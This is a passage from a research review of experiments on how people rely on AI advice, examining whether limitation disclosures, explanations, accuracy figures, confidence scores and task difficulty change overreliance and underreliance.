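The "limitations" group, who learned most about the AI's weaknesses, trusted its predictions most. A check after the introduction showed that they understood the system's limits better than the other groups did, so they had noticed the warning. The only statistically significant difference in trust was between the "limitations" and "low information" groups. This difference appeared when people rated individual cases, but it disappeared in a general questionnaire about trust in the system once Ventura and colleagues controlled for people's prior tendency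 to trust AI and other background differences.

Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration, as the distance between people's ratings and several measures of the AI's actual performance. The "limitations" group differed significantly from the "low information" group on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy, which they read as partial support for disclosing limits. But only the "limitations" group had seen example predictions, so the difference may not be due to the disclosure. The "full disclosure" group saw the same kinds of examples without the demonstration, so comparing it with the "limitations" group isolates the effect of the warning. Those two groups did not differ significantly in trust or calibration. The extra material as a whole may have had a small effect, but there is little evidence that the warning itself did.

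The cases people saw during the task seem to have mattered more than the introduction. Each person received one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the introduction added about 3%. This gap probably overstates the influence of the cases, because several of the measures of AI quality differed between the sets. Even people who gave every case the same rating would have looked better calibrated on some sets than on others. The two influences were similar for the trust ratings themselves, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

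The pilots and air traffic controllers in Lee and See's review benefited more from learning about their aids' limits, perhaps because they could recognise when the aids were unreliable. Learning that a blurred photograph can mislead an AI doesn't help a member of the public when all the photographs look sharp.

### Explaining individual answers

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explaining an AI's answers made people more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research on large language models with the same result. An explanation of a single answer could help people more than a general introduction to the system if it showed whether that answer was correct. People would then accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones.

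Explanations that work this way can still raise people's scores. In the earlier example, a user disagrees with an AI on 50 questions, and the AI is right on 35 of them. If explanations make this user 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, they gain 3.5 right answers on average and lose 1.5. The user's score rises even though they are no better at spotting mistakes, and the same explanations would lower it if the AI were usually wrong when the two disagreed. An experiment that reports only final accuracy can therefore make explanations look informative when they have only made people more compliant.

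This pattern may arise because people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and pay little attention to whether the reasons it gives are any good. If so, an explanation without content should raise trust about as much as a real one. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no useful information did raise trust to about the same level as genuine ones. Older research on machines also supports this account. Lee and See describe pilots who were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, and readers who thought a research article more trustworthy when it carried a formal photograph of its author. The skin lesion study is consistent with this account too, since neither unconfident examples nor a demonstration of the AI's weaknesses made people trust it less.

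These findings don't prove that people were inferring competence. Eiband's result concerns trust, and people may trust a system more without accepting more of its wrong answers. An explanation can also mislead people who attend to its reasons, by making a plausible case for a false conclusion. To help tell whether people infer competence or are persuaded by the content, an experiment could attach empty explanations to some wrong answers and detailed but mistaken explanations to others, then count how often people accept the answers. If both kinds of explanation raised acceptance equally, the content could not explain much of the increase.

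Afroogh and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than poor design. They argue that when a model is too complex to read directly, a faithful explanation produced afterwards would be too complicated for most users, and any version simple enough for them to follow would misdescribe the model. They cite a test in which GPT-4, a 2023 language model, judged news claims and gave wrong reasons in a quarter of its explanations for correct verdicts. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's outputs and certify it, so that people could rely on it as doctors relied on paracetamol for decades, without fully understanding how it works.

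Some of the evidence Afroogh and colleagues cite is weaker than it looks. In one study of 457 clinicians, biased AI advice with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. Since the advice itself was biased, the drop shows that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but not that they caused the errors. Afroogh and colleagues also criticize explanations for sometimes reducing trust by alerting people to a system's limits, though they concede that this could be a success. Certification is limited too, because it indicates how good a system is in general but not whether to trust a particular answer.

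The dilemma also assumes that an explanation has to describe the model's inner workings to be useful. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful when it lets a person verify the answer. If a chatbot says that a tenant must give two months' notice and points to the clause in the lease, the tenant can read the clause, whether or not the model actually used it to reach the answer. Afroogh and colleagues themselves give an example of an explanation that doesn't help in this way, a heat map on a mammogram. It highlights the lump that the radiologist has already found but doesn't help her decide whether to take a biopsy.

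Experiments partly support this reply. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance in a maze task when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. To keep trust from affecting the results, the researchers said nothing about the AI's accuracy and avoided describing it in humanlike terms. Much of the evidence against explanations may come from kinds that give users little to check. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explainable AI systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. Few let users explore the system interactively, the feature that most improved their understanding.

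Even a checkable explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't check it. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, people could consult the AI's explanations and the evidence behind them. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence (r = −.29). The correlation is modest and doesn't establish which came first, but one participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

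## Does telling users how accurate a system is correct their trust?

Telling people how often a system is right seems the most direct way to correct a mistaken view of it. A designer can give an overall accuracy figure, such as "right 90% of the time", or show a confidence score beside each answer. Either can change how often people take an AI's advice, but that only helps if they accept more of the right answers or reject more of the wrong ones.

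### An overall accuracy figure

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on how a stated accuracy figure affects trust. In the first, 1,994 people looked at 40 real speed dates and predicted, with a model's advice, whether one person would want to see the other again. Some participants saw no accuracy figure for the model. The others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of cases. Each figure was true of a different model, but all four models made identical predictions on the 40 dates, so any difference in reliance between the groups came from the figure.

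People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people told a lower figure or none. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy explained about 1% of the variation in switching, down from 6%.

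Two further experiments varied the model's score that people saw at the halfway point. When the model had got everything right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still switched to its answer more often than those who had read 60%. When it had got only 55% right, that difference disappeared, but a wider gap between the stated figures, 50% against 90%, still had an effect. An advertised accuracy can therefore keep some influence after a system has performed badly.

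These results don't show that people relied on the model more wisely, because in the first experiment people who read "60%" and people who read "95%" got the same advice. The figures were accurate for the earlier test cases but not for the cases participants saw. The same mismatch can occur whenever a system is used on cases unlike those its developers tested it on.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) studied people's tendency to rely too little on accurate systems, perhaps because they don't grasp what a percentage means in practice. In the main study, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third read this along with a comparison, for example that the AI was about as reliable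 as a five-day weather forecast. The AI got seven of the ten cases right, while a pilot group working alone got 43% right, so people had good reason to take its advice.

Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people took the advice. Final accuracy was 54% for people given the advice alone, 55% for those given the figure, and 48% for those given the most help, a comparison. A follow-up study in which 248 people each saw several comparisons also found no improvement in their reliance on the advice.

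He and colleagues think that people relied too little on the AI because they overestimated their own skill. That is plausible, but the study didn't ask participants to estimate their own accuracy. Alternatively, the 75% figure may have been too close to what people already assumed. In He and colleagues' summary of the speed dating results, people switched in about 30% of disagreements whether they saw no figure, 60% or 70%, and only the two highest figures raised the rate. The loan study also had no objective test of understanding, and 14 of the 57 people who criticised the comparisons said the percentage was already clear enough. The results are evidence against poor understanding as the main cause of underreliance, at least for a moderately accurate system.

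### Why an average cannot show which answers to reject

Even a user who understands an accuracy figure can't tell from it which answers are wrong. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who knows this but can't judge individual answers might accept 80 at random and reverse the other 20. On average, they would reverse 16 right answers and only 4 wrong ones. That would leave them with 68 right answers, the 64 they accepted and the 4 they corrected, compared with 80 if they had accepted everything.

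The accuracy figure can help this user decide whether to use the AI at all, or whom to believe when they have no other information. To do better than always following the AI, they need information that helps them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Scores are calibrated if answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Suppose an AI gives 50 answers a score of 96%, and 48 of them are right. It gives another 50 a score of 64%, and 32 of them are right. A user who is right 70% of the time on both groups should accept the first 50 answers and use their own judgment on the rest. They would get 83 right on average, compared with 80 from always following the AI and 70 from working alone.

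The benefit comes from how much the scores vary between answers as well as from their calibration. If the AI marked all 100 answers 80%, its scores would be calibrated, but users would learn nothing from them beyond the overall average.

### When the confidence score is wrong

Real systems often have badly calibrated confidence scores. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects users by asking 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% of these photographs right. The design was again two-stage, and the AI gave a percentage confidence score with each answer. Participants judged ten practice photographs, without learning the right answers, and then 30 more. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or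 80%, depending on the group.

Another 126 people did the same task with extra help. Before the practice round, they read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During practice, they learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy.

| AI's average confidence | Help | Noticed that scores were too low or too high | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
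|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | None | 29% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | None | – | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | None | 26% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Statement and feedback | 76% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | Statement and feedback | – | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | Statement and feedback | 74% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

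Misuse here is how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, and disuse is how often they did not switch to it when it was right. Both rates seem to include photographs on which the person had agreed with the AI from the start, which would explain why disuse is so high. They therefore differ from the overreliance and underreliance rates defined earlier, but they can still be compared across the groups. Li and colleagues also used "well calibrated" more loosely than the definition above, since they matched only the average score to the average accuracy.

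Without help, confidence scores that were too high raised misuse from 28.2% to 41.3%, and scores that were too low raised disuse from 73.0% to 83.3%. Either error took away much of the benefit of having an AI. Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and kept the AI's accuracy the same, so differences in participants' effort or ability don't explain the extra misuse. People used the scores as intended, treating a higher score as a reason to accept an answer, but the scores were wrong.

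Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, but they had little chance to. They never learned the right answers, so they could judge the AI only against their own guesses. Ten practice photographs would have been too few even with feedback. An AI that was right 80% of the time would still score seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time, so a score of seven wouldn't have shown that 80% confidence was too high.

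Poorly calibrated scores explain only the difference in misuse between the groups. People with the well-calibrated AI still switched to its answer on 28.2% of the photographs it got wrong.

### Warning people about the scores

With the statement and feedback, 74% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and misuse fell to 31.6%. But disuse rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. People became more cautious about the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. Their average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although they were as accurate as before.

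Li and colleagues suggest that people who learn an AI is overconfident may see this as arrogance and lose faith in everything else about the system, rather than subtracting 10 points from scores that run 10 points too high. The wording of the statement may also have made people more cautious. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Anyone who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too heavily, though participants did see the AI's actual accuracy at the end of practice. They received both the statement and this feedback, and the groups without help were in a separate experiment, so it isn't clear which of the two made people more cautious.

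### Confidence that points the right way or the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, shows how closely people follow confidence labels. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering alone, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labeled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in an earlier pilot got only about 26% right.

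Fregosi and colleagues called a confidence label calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated otherwise. Advice with calibrated labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, but advice with miscalibrated labels raised it by only 2. People who started with a wrong answer corrected it more often than not when the AI was right and showed high confidence. When the AI was right but showed low confidence, they kept a wrong answer roughly six times as often as they corrected it.

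The gap between 20 and 2 points doesn't measure the benefit of using a calibrated system. Everyone saw both kinds of label from the same AI, and the researchers sorted the labels by whether they happened to match the answer. A calibrated system in the usual sense would also give some wrong answers with high confidence, since one in ten of its answers marked 90% would be wrong. The two kinds of label also came with different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in puzzle difficulty may explain some of the gap. The result does show that the labels influenced people, for better or worse depending on whether the labels matched the answer.

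The confidence labels in the experiment were almost useless for judging whether the advice was correct. Excluding the five medium labels, eight were right (high confidence on correct advice or low confidence on incorrect advice) and seven were wrong. Participants still rated high-confidence advice as clearly more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4). Their ratings depended much less on whether the label was right (2.21 against 2.09).

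### When people ignore or misread confidence

People don't always give confidence scores this much weight. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the speed dating task again and showed people the model's overall accuracy as well as a confidence score for each prediction. Models with higher confidence made people more likely to believe that a prediction was correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves halfway through affected whether they followed predictions. Li's participants had no accuracy figure when they worked without help, which may be why the scores influenced them so much, but this is only a likely explanation because the tasks also differed.

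Some people also misread the scores. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users in March 2025. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but some of these readings would mislead a user even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

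Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answers came with different displays of confidence or sources, or with neither. The displays slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever display they saw. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted differently. In a separate survey of 1,000 US users, most said they checked chatbot answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. Few relied on the chatbot's stated confidence for this.

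### Benchmark scores and general warnings

Chatbot users rarely see a calibrated score beside each answer. They are more likely to see a benchmark score, which shows how a model did on a fixed set of test questions, or a warning under the chat window that the AI can make mistakes.

A benchmark score is an overall accuracy figure, so it has the same limits. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that a very high score might make people more willing to follow a chatbot at first, but it can't show them which answers to reject. The accuracy figures in that experiment came from other speed dates, so they were closer to the participants' task than a benchmark score is to a user's own questions. A model's score on its own also may not indicate how well people will do with its help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study by Bean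 and colleagues in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did on their own, and no more often than people using their ordinary sources of information.

General warnings have done little in the trials so far. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report a randomised trial with medical students using ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning did not significantly change how the students took its advice. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. They also cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce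 the influence of particular false claims.

A general warning has the same weakness as an average accuracy figure, because it applies equally to every answer. Users who take it seriously can only become more suspicious of everything, so they will also reject more correct answers. Many users have also seen the warning so often that they may no longer learn anything new from it.

Warnings about particular kinds of error look more promising. In work described by Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail, which helped them spot errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three tasks. The warning in the skin lesion study had no such clear benefit. Specific warnings can also make people too cautious. In a study cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of a chatbot's answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject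 more correct answers.

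## Do people rely on AI more because the task is hard?

People tend to follow AI advice more often when a task is hard, and they accept more wrong advice too. But tasks can be hard in two ways. A task has high effort difficulty when it takes a lot of work to find an answer that is clear once found, such as a particular clause in a 200-page contract. High decision difficulty means that it is hard to choose between several plausible answers, however much effort a person makes. For example, an unclear medical scan may take a doctor no longer to read than a clear one, but two diagnoses may fit it about equally well.

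In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) distinguished the effort a task takes from the difficulty of choosing an answer. Earlier experiments with mazes had varied only the effort, but in many real tasks, such as reading medical images, the hard part is choosing an answer. Explanations reduced overreliance on the hard versions of a task when researchers made it more laborious, but helped only on the easy versions when Zhang and colleagues made the answers harder to choose between.

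### How hard a task feels

People's reliance seems to depend more on how difficult they find a task than on how complex it is. In *The effect of individual and task characteristics on decision aid reliance*, Parkes (2017) asked 65 novices and 65 experienced practitioners to work on two insolvency cases with a computerised decision aid. Case complexity and expertise were both related to reliance, but only through how difficult the person found the case. The same case could therefore lead a beginner to depend on the aid and leave an expert unaffected. Parkes measured perceived difficulty instead of assigning it, so something else, such as low confidence, might have raised both perceived difficulty and reliance.

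*AI Knows Best?* (2025) fits this pattern. It compared how tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's suggested label and that label was wrong, tutors gave wrong answers 66% of the time and the public 76%. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, but the two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so a simple gap in ability doesn't easily explain the difference. The tutors' advantage was not significant when the AI gave only written reasons as an explanation, but it was significant when the AI combined them with highlighting.

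People may also turn to AI in cases where it is less reliable. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied cases unlike a model's training data. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, people relied on the model more in these cases because they thought they themselves did worse. Models usually do worse on unfamiliar cases too, so people who consider only how hard a case is for them may defer to the model when it is also more likely to be wrong.

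Saving effort can't be the only reason reliance rises with difficulty. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments comparing advice from an algorithm with advice from a crowd. As the task became harder, participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight relative to the crowd's. Copying either source takes about the same effort, so participants must also have thought the algorithm was better suited to hard problems. They still judged the quality of its advice, and discounted inaccurate advice from the algorithm more heavily than equally inaccurate advice from the crowd.

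Difficulty doesn't always increase reliance. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cao and Huang in which people looked at the AI's recommendations for longer on harder tasks but did not agree with them more often. Raees and Papangelis found in their review that researchers often leave out difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance, which means many studies can't help answer the question.

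### Comparing the cost of checking with the risk of following

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the time and effort involved against the benefits. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes the least effort but risks a mistake. People don't use a suggested reply for an important email to their boss without reading it first, for example, because a mistake could have serious consequences and reading the reply takes seconds.

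A simple formula shows what this account predicts. Suppose that a right answer is worth B to someone and that the AI is right with probability p. Accepting its answers without looking is worth pB on average. Suppose also that checking always leads to the right answer, because the person solves the problem whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. Checking is then worth B minus c, the average cost of the effort involved. It is worthwhile only if

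c < (1 − p)B

With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a reward of 50 cents for each right answer, a person should check its answer when the effort costs them less than 10 cents. If the reward is one cent, the effort must cost less than a fifth of a cent. The formula also implies that a better AI gives people less reason to check. At 99% accuracy, a 50-cent reward justifies only half a cent's worth of effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit subconsciously, and that different people put different values on the same effort.

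On this account, when the AI gives only an answer, overreliance should rise with the effort the task takes, because people can check the answer only by solving the problem themselves. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving, but should do little if the problem is already easy or the explanation is hard to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought earlier experiments had found little benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In the food experiment in *To Trust or to Think*, for example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient took about as much work as judging the whole meal.

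### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes because they could make a maze take more work to solve without making its answer less certain. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. The easy mazes were 10×10 squares, the medium ones 25×25 and the hard ones 50×50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies.

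Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. The five studies had 731 participants in total, some of whom counted in more than one comparison.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
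| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted route | Overreliance on bare suggestions rose with difficulty; the route reduced it only in hard mazes |
| 2 | 340, including 170 from study 1 | Highlighted or written route | Less overreliance with the highlighted route in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286, including 255 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the route made the AI's error, in hard mazes | No overreliance when a change of colour marked the error |
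| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer, in hard mazes | Less overreliance at the higher rate |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to see a route | People gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighted routes than for written ones |

In the first study, the highlighted route made almost no difference in the easy mazes. The estimated benefit was larger in the medium mazes and largest in the hard ones, but only the hard-maze result was clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimates for medium and hard mazes were too imprecise to show a threshold at which explanations start to help.

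The written route contained the same information as the highlighted one, but people had to trace it through the maze step by step. It didn't reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty compared with giving no explanation. It didn't increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that people comply more whenever an AI gives reasons. In the third study, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small and each person saw only about three wrong suggestions, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

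The fourth study provides the most direct evidence that people weigh effort against reward. Each participant solved half of the mazes for one cent per right answer and half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. A general belief about the AI doesn't easily explain this, because the same people used the same AI, and it was equally accurate at both rates. In the speed dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, a bonus of 10 cents didn't detectably change how much people relied on the AI. The bonus may have been too small, or the task may have left little room for effort to help, since people can't work out whether a stranger wants a second date as they can work out the right exit from a maze.

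The fifth study measured how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the suggestion and its route for fewer credits, starting at 50. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each of five choices to find the amount at which a participant had no preference. Someone with no preference between 100 credits without the route and 60 with it valued the route at 40. On average, participants valued a highlighted route about 17 credits more in a medium maze than in an easy one. In medium mazes, they valued a highlighted route about 19 credits more than a written one.

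### Was it effort or trust?

People might follow an AI more in hard mazes because they trust it more, so Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust the same across the groups. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, avoided humanlike descriptions of it, called its answers "suggestions", and told participants that they could reject them. During the main test, they also didn't tell participants which answers were right, because people's opinion of an AI can change sharply after they see it make a mistake.

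These precautions make trust a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. Participants did learn the right answers during practice, when they solved mazes alone and then with the AI. Someone who struggled with 50×50 mazes might have concluded that the AI was better at them, which would increase reliance even if checking took no effort. The first study can't separate this loss of self-confidence from reluctance to search a large maze. The experiments that varied pay or the form of the explanation separate the two explanations better, since neither change made the maze harder.

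Part of the rise in overreliance may also come from guessing, because the researchers counted every match with a wrong suggestion as overreliance and didn't record what people would have answered alone. Someone who guesses among four exits will match a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time, and people have more reason to guess in a large maze. This problem doesn't undermine the comparisons between explanations, because those groups faced mazes of the same size.

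The effect may also be hard to reproduce outside mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tested the idea with questions about Wikipedia articles, using one paragraph as the easy version and five as the hard one. They stopped early because the effect did not appear to be large. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text for key words, so five paragraphs may not have been much more work than one. The researchers then switched to mazes, where they could control the effort much better. The maze studies therefore show that explanations can reduce overreliance under favourable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

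### Choosing between plausible answers

Zhang and colleagues kept the effort roughly constant and varied how clear the answer was. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against the prediction.

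To measure decision difficulty, Zhang and colleagues looked at how far people disagreed when they classified a biography without AI. If a is the share who chose the commonest answer, the difficulty score is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is the lowest possible share for the most common of five answers. The score is 0 if everyone agrees (a = 1), 0.5 if 60% choose the same profession, and 1 if people spread evenly over all five professions (a = 0.2). The formula measures agreement, not accuracy, so a biography that everyone misclassified in the same way would count as easy.

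The experiment focused on 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Zhang and colleagues started with 30 and asked 12 volunteers to label them. They dropped 11 because the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's mistake, then chose 14 of the other 19 to cover a range of difficulty. Dropping those 11 made participants less likely to agree with the wrong AI simply because they had made the same mistake themselves.

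In the main experiment, each of the 200 participants labelled nine of the 14 biographies alone. They then saw the other five, each with the AI's wrong prediction, mixed in with 14 biographies the AI had classified correctly. They never learned which answers were right or how accurate the AI was. Difficulty scores ran from 0.1 to 0.66, so even on the most ambiguous biography about 47% of people agreed on one profession.

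Agreement with the AI's wrong answers rose steeply with difficulty, whether or not people saw explanations. On the easiest biographies, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about three times as high without explanations as with them. The benefit of explanations shrank as the biographies became more ambiguous. On the hardest ones, people who saw explanations agreed with wrong answers slightly more often than those who didn't.

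The statistical evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The effect of explanations changed with difficulty, but this change was only just statistically significant (p = .039). Zhang and colleagues also divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and compared people's answers with those given without AI. Both versions of the AI increased agreement with the wrong answer in every group, and in no group did the increase differ significantly between people with and without explanations. Results for accuracy followed the same pattern, but the change with difficulty was not significant (p = .118).

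Another limitation is that the study used only 14 biographies. Its 200 participants provide a good estimate of how people respond to those texts, but a few unusual biographies at either end of the scale could have produced much of the pattern. The evidence that overreliance rises with decision difficulty is much stronger than the evidence that explanations make things worse on hard decisions. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports two studies with different methods and decision tasks. In both, people could often rely on AI appropriately for easy decisions but became much more overreliant on difficult ones.

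Participants seemed unaware of these influences. In an optional survey afterwards, 91 people said how much they had thought about the AI's wrong predictions, and their answers did not vary significantly with difficulty. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that people weigh effort subconsciously, although participants may also have forgotten how they reached each answer.

### Why explanations help with some hard tasks

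The maze and biography results are easier to reconcile if reliance depends mainly on how easily people can check the answer, as Fok and Weld's argument about verification implies. They compare a maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions can take a very long time to find but little time to check. Someone who would need minutes to find a way through a large maze can follow a highlighted line in seconds.

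Highlighted words don't offer a comparable check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme. The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to call the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will find the AI's answer plausible. Highlighting works much better for a question such as where Einstein was born, if the highlighted sentence names the town and comes from a trusted source.

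| Task and explanation | Finding the answer alone | Checking with the explanation | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted route | Easy | Easy | No clear effect |
| Large maze, highlighted route | Laborious | Easy | Reduction |
| Large maze, written route | Laborious | Laborious | No clear effect |
| Clear biography, highlighted words | Easy | Easy | Reduction |
| Ambiguous biography, highlighted words | Uncertain | Uncertain | No reduction |

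The clear biographies don't fit the cost-benefit account well. A short biography takes little effort to read, so highlighted words save almost none, and Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect on easy decisions. The explanation may have helped because readers already had a good idea of the answer and could see that the AI was relying on the wrong words. Small mazes may have left little room for improvement, since the researchers kept only those that all six testers had solved alone, but some people got even the clearest biographies wrong because of the AI.

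Research on human groups may explain why the ambiguous biographies were different. Fok and Weld cite work by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on when a group adopts the right answer from one of its members. One condition is that the members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution. In a maze, anyone who knows that a path can't cross a wall meets this condition. A reader who can't tell whether a biography describes a professor or a psychologist may not know which words should decide it, so an explanation that points to some of them doesn't help. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, cited by Zhang and colleagues, explanations of this kind improved people's reliance on AI in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew less about.

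Fok and Weld also collected 29 comparisons from earlier research and recorded whether people with AI explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in only five comparisons, and people with explanations did better than both in all five. None of the other 24 clearly showed this advantage, although three were ambiguous because people did equally well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. Whether a team can beat both also depends on how far apart human and AI accuracy are.

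If people can check answers reliably, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If its explanations let people recognise every correct answer, someone who is right 80% of the time alone can accept those answers and solve the rest, which raises their expected accuracy to 82%. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone improves to 55%.

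Most real explanations let people check an answer only partially. If a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is impossible, but another route to the same exit might exist. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every correct suggestion a valid route, so in their maze experiments an invalid route always meant a wrong exit. Real systems sometimes give a bad reason for a right answer, and people who reject the answer because of the bad reason make a mistake. Even people who avoid that mistake have to solve the problem from scratch.

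The same explanation can also stop being useful when the question changes. If someone wants to know which of three exits has the shortest route, a drawing of one route doesn't show whether another is shorter. Fok and Weld conjecture that seeing the shortest route to each exit would help and seeing only one would not, but they did not test this. Similarly, if a chatbot recommends one of three mortgages and explains only why that one is good, the customer still needs the costs of all three to check the recommendation.

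### Hard questions for language models

Recent work with language models also finds that people have trouble rejecting wrong answers in difficult cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. When people saw the model's two leading answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right. On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People who saw the model's output adopted its incorrect answers more often than not.

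People gained most when the model was already right, but these figures don't show that its advice did harm overall. Weighting the two gains by the number of questions gives an average improvement of about 10 points. The researchers also tried giving people parts of each problem to solve without showing them the model's answers. This protected people from the model's mistakes and avoided the imbalance, but on questions the model had got right, they scored 25.1 points lower than when they saw its two leading answers.

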